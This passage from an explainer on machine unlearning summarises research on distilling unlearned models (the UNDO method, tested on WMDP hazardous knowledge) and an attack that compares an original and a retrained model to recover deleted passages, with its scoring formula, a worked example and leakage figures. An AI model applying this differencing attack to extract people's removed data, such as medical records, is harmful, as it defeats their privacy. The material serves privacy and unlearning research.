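The difference fell almost to zero on both English and Korean text, so the two models behaved nearly identically. But when Lee and colleagues fine-tuned both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model relearned it much faster than the English-only model learned it. Its weights still contained something useful for Korean that its outputs no longer showed. A third model, which started from random weights and was trained only to imitate the English-only model, learned Korean about as slowly as that model did. An arithmetic experiment, in which multiplication and division were the skills to forget, showed the same pattern.

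Researchers applied ordinary unlearning methods to a model, then trained a new, randomly initialised model on its outputs, a process called distillation. The new model learned the wanted behaviour but not most of the unwanted ability still hidden in the first. In some cases it relearned that ability almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. The result depended on how well the first model had been unlearned. In the arithmetic experiment, the model unlearned with RMU had only 62% accuracy on the skills it was meant to keep, compared with 80% for a method that makes the model's predictions uncertain, and distillation helped the RMU model less.

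Starting from random weights is expensive, so they also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation. This method, called UNDO, changes the weights to

$$\theta_{\text{perturbed}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N,$$

where $N$ is random noise, $\alpha$ sets how much of the old weights to discard and $\beta$ scales the noise. With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, a weight of 0.5 shrinks to 0.2 before the noise is added. A larger $\alpha$ makes relearning slower but the repair longer. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data, for 60% to 80% of the compute. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data, whereas a filter has to check every document.

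These figures come from small models made for the experiments, and the results on WMDP were less impressive. UNDO made Gemma 2, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, more resistant to relearning hazardous biology and cybersecurity, but its MMLU score dropped by 4.88%. Other methods offered a similar balance between robustness and general ability. Lee and colleagues blame the short repair, which used only 0.015% as much text as the original training. They measured robustness by fine-tuning, so the experiments don't show whether a soft prompt could recover anything from a distilled model.

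UNDO is most useful to a developer who already plans to distil a large model into a smaller one, since unlearning the large model first adds little compute. It still takes far too much compute for individual deletion requests, at 60% of what retraining needs.

### When someone has kept the earlier model

Retraining without a person's data may not protect that person if someone still has the old model. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard* (later retitled *Unlearned but Not Forgotten*), used the differences between the two models to work out what had been removed. For each possible next token $v$, their attack calculates the score

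$$\log q(v) = \log p_{\text{new}}(v) + w\big(\log p_{\text{old}}(v) - \log p_{\text{new}}(v)\big),$$

where $w$ is greater than 1 and exaggerates the change between the models. The attack considers only tokens that the old model finds reasonably likely, to avoid nonsense.

Suppose a sentence about an invented author's birthplace can end in two ways. The old model gives "London" a probability of 0.5 and "Kuwait City" 0.3, while the new model gives them 0.6 and 0.05. The old model alone would answer "London". With $w = 2$, the score is the logarithm of $p_{\text{old}}^2/p_{\text{new}}$. This ratio is 0.42 for "London" and 1.8 for "Kuwait City", so "Kuwait City" scores higher. Removing the author's data made "Kuwait City" much less likely, and the score uses that drop to recover the correct answer.

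Wu and colleagues fine-tuned two models on several datasets, then repeated the fine-tuning from the same starting point with a tenth of the data removed. The attacker usually knew the first half of each removed passage, but on TOFU knew the question instead. The table gives the percentage of removed passages for which the attack recovered every missing word in the right order.

| Data and model | New model only | Old model only | Both models |
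|---|---|---|---|
| BBC news, Phi-1.5 | 0.4 | 10.1 | 22.4 |
| BBC news, Llama 2 | 1.3 | 38.4 | 43.8 |
| TOFU, Phi-1.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 | 12.0 |
| TOFU, Llama 2 | 1.0 | 9.3 | 13.3 |
| General biology, Phi-1.5 | 0.9 | 6.9 | 19.2 |
| General biology, Llama 2 | 0.6 | 5.0 | 7.5 |

One test used invented medical records, and the attacker might know a patient's name, date of birth or date of visit. The old model alone revealed 14% of the records, and both models together revealed 21%.

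The retrained model leaked very little by itself, so these results don't show that retraining fails to remove data. Most of what the attacker recovered from Llama 2 was available from the old model alone. Having the new model as well let the attacker recover more, by comparing the two to see what had changed.

The experiments also repeated only the fine-tuning, so nearly everything else about the two models stayed the same. If a developer repeated all of pretraining, many unrelated differences might obscure the effect of one person's data. Wu and colleagues tested a weaker version of this by adding unrelated text to the retraining data, but even ten times as much text as had been removed reduced the leakage only slightly. Adding enough noise to the training brought the leakage down to roughly the level of the old model alone, but also erased most of what the model had learned from the data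 it was meant to keep.

The developer of a closed model can delete the old version, although an attacker may have saved some of its output probabilities, but the developer of an open-weight model can't recall the copies people have downloaded. When Casper and colleagues wrote, people were downloading OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b more than 3 million times a month. If OpenAI had to remove someone's data, a version retrained without it would protect that person from new users who had only that version. Anyone who had kept the original could still attack it, and could also compare the two versions.
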